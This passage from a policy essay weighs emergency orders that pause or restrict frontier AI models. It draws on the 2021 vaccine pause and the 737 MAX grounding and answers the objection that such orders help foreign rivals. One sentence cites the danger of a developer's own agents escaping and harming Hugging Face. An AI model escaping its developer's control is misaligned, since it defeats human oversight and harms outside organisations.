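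The advisers relied on a model of the next six months, in which resuming at half the previous rate could prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths from COVID-19, depending on how fast the virus spread, and cause about 26 cases of the clotting syndrome. Those figures estimate the benefit of resuming, not the harm done by the ten-day pause.

As a rough upper estimate, ten days of vaccination at the full previous rate might have prevented about 65 to 160 deaths, if nobody who missed a dose ever got a replacement. Most people probably did get one, since two other vaccines were available, so the pause presumably led to far fewer deaths than that. The pause itself prevented only about three clotting cases and perhaps one death. If even one missed dose in 100 was never replaced, the pause could have led to about as many deaths as it directly prevented.

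But much of the pause's value lay in doctors learning which patients were most at risk, and that heparin, a common treatment for blood clots, was unsafe for these patients. Officials might have achieved some of this with an urgent warning alone. On 13 April, however, nobody knew whether the six cases were nearly all of them or the first of hundreds.

Ten days was also about the right length for the pause. Symptoms usually began around eight days after vaccination, so new cases from doses already given would appear in that time, and officials could gather evidence without exposing anyone else to the risk. But a suspended AI model produces no new incidents, so auditors have to rely on tests and old records, and may learn much less from waiting.

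The balance of benefits and risks depended on age. A million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would prevent about six COVID-19 deaths and cause about seven clotting cases. The same number given to women aged 50 and over would prevent 394 deaths and cause one clotting case. The pause therefore protected younger women but put older people who still needed a vaccine at greater risk.

In the model, restricting the vaccine to people over 50 would have cut the expected clotting cases from 26 to two but given up most of the lives saved. The advisers chose a warning instead. MacNeil and colleagues report concerns that age limits would be harder to administer, reduce people's choice, and affect those who had trouble getting a vaccine or returning for a second dose. Narrower restrictions on an AI model can have similar drawbacks, for example when a developer can't reliably check which customers qualify.

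The vaccine case supports pausing quickly and reviewing soon, but AI officials would have a harder job. The health agencies could count doses and patients, but an AI auditor may have no comparable record of near misses. One person's blood clot did not make anyone else's more likely, while a single AI failure could harm thousands at once. The agencies also only recommended the pause, so they did not have to defend an order against a company whose main product was at stake.

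A danger can still be real after officials lift a restriction. The clotting risk was rare but real, and in May 2022 US regulators limited the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another one. Officials could likewise restore an AI model after two weeks and restrict it again months later, as better evidence and alternatives appear.

### Foreign rivals

Critics object that an American emergency order would help Chinese developers catch up, because it binds American developers. This objection is influential in Washington, where, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes, several of President Trump's executive orders have aimed to strengthen the country's position in global AI competition. The objection combines two separate claims, that restrictions have greater drawbacks than they seem to and that they prevent less harm than they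 seem to.

Suppose the leading American developer is six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival. A complete 45-day halt could cut that lead by about a quarter. But an order would normally restrict one developer while its American competitors continued working, so the country's lead would shrink by less. And if the order covered only public access, the developer could keep training its next model.

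The loss of foreign customers might last longer. A German bank that lost access to Fable 5 within hours in June might choose a less capable model next time if it expected access to be more reliable. Many customers could do the same if the United States suspended models often and unpredictably.

In the worked case, waiting would be the better choice only if these losses raised the cost of a 45-day suspension from $2 billion to more than $5.2 billion. That is possible for a very popular model. A Secretary who rejected a referral for this reason could publish the estimate so that Congress could challenge it.

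The second claim is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a Chinese model gives the same help with cyberattacks, suspending the American one may prevent very few attacks and may leave defenders worse off, so the Secretary should consider how much an order would achieve. But foreign models make almost no difference when the danger is that the developer's own agents will escape. Hugging Face would have been harmed just as much in July if China had had an equally capable model.

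Supporters of emergency powers reply, largely correctly, that narrow, short orders do little competitive harm. An order to keep safety filters on during cyber work gives a foreign developer almost no advantage, and a ten-day suspension gives it very little time. An order to secure badly protected weights could even preserve the American lead, because stealing a frontier model is much cheaper than training one.

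The reply is weaker when a repair takes longer than expected, as it did with the 737 MAX, because an order meant to last two weeks could become a halt of several months. It is also weak when every leading American model shares a danger, since officials might have to restrict several developers at once. In either case the competitive harm could be large, and the order would need a correspondingly strong reason.

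A catastrophe would also damage the country's competitive position. Foreign regulators grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, so airlines could not have flown it widely abroad even if the FAA had never acted. In 2019 Boeing's European rival Airbus delivered more than twice as many aircraft as Boeing. Foreign governments might ban an American AI model after a disaster, possibly for longer than an early American order would have lasted.

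The United States can protect its lead over China by restricting access to chips, without leaving a dangerous American model running, though such controls are slow and imperfect. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. That many chips would probably help Chinese developers far more than suspending one American model for a few weeks would. In November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and members of both parties want tighter limits.
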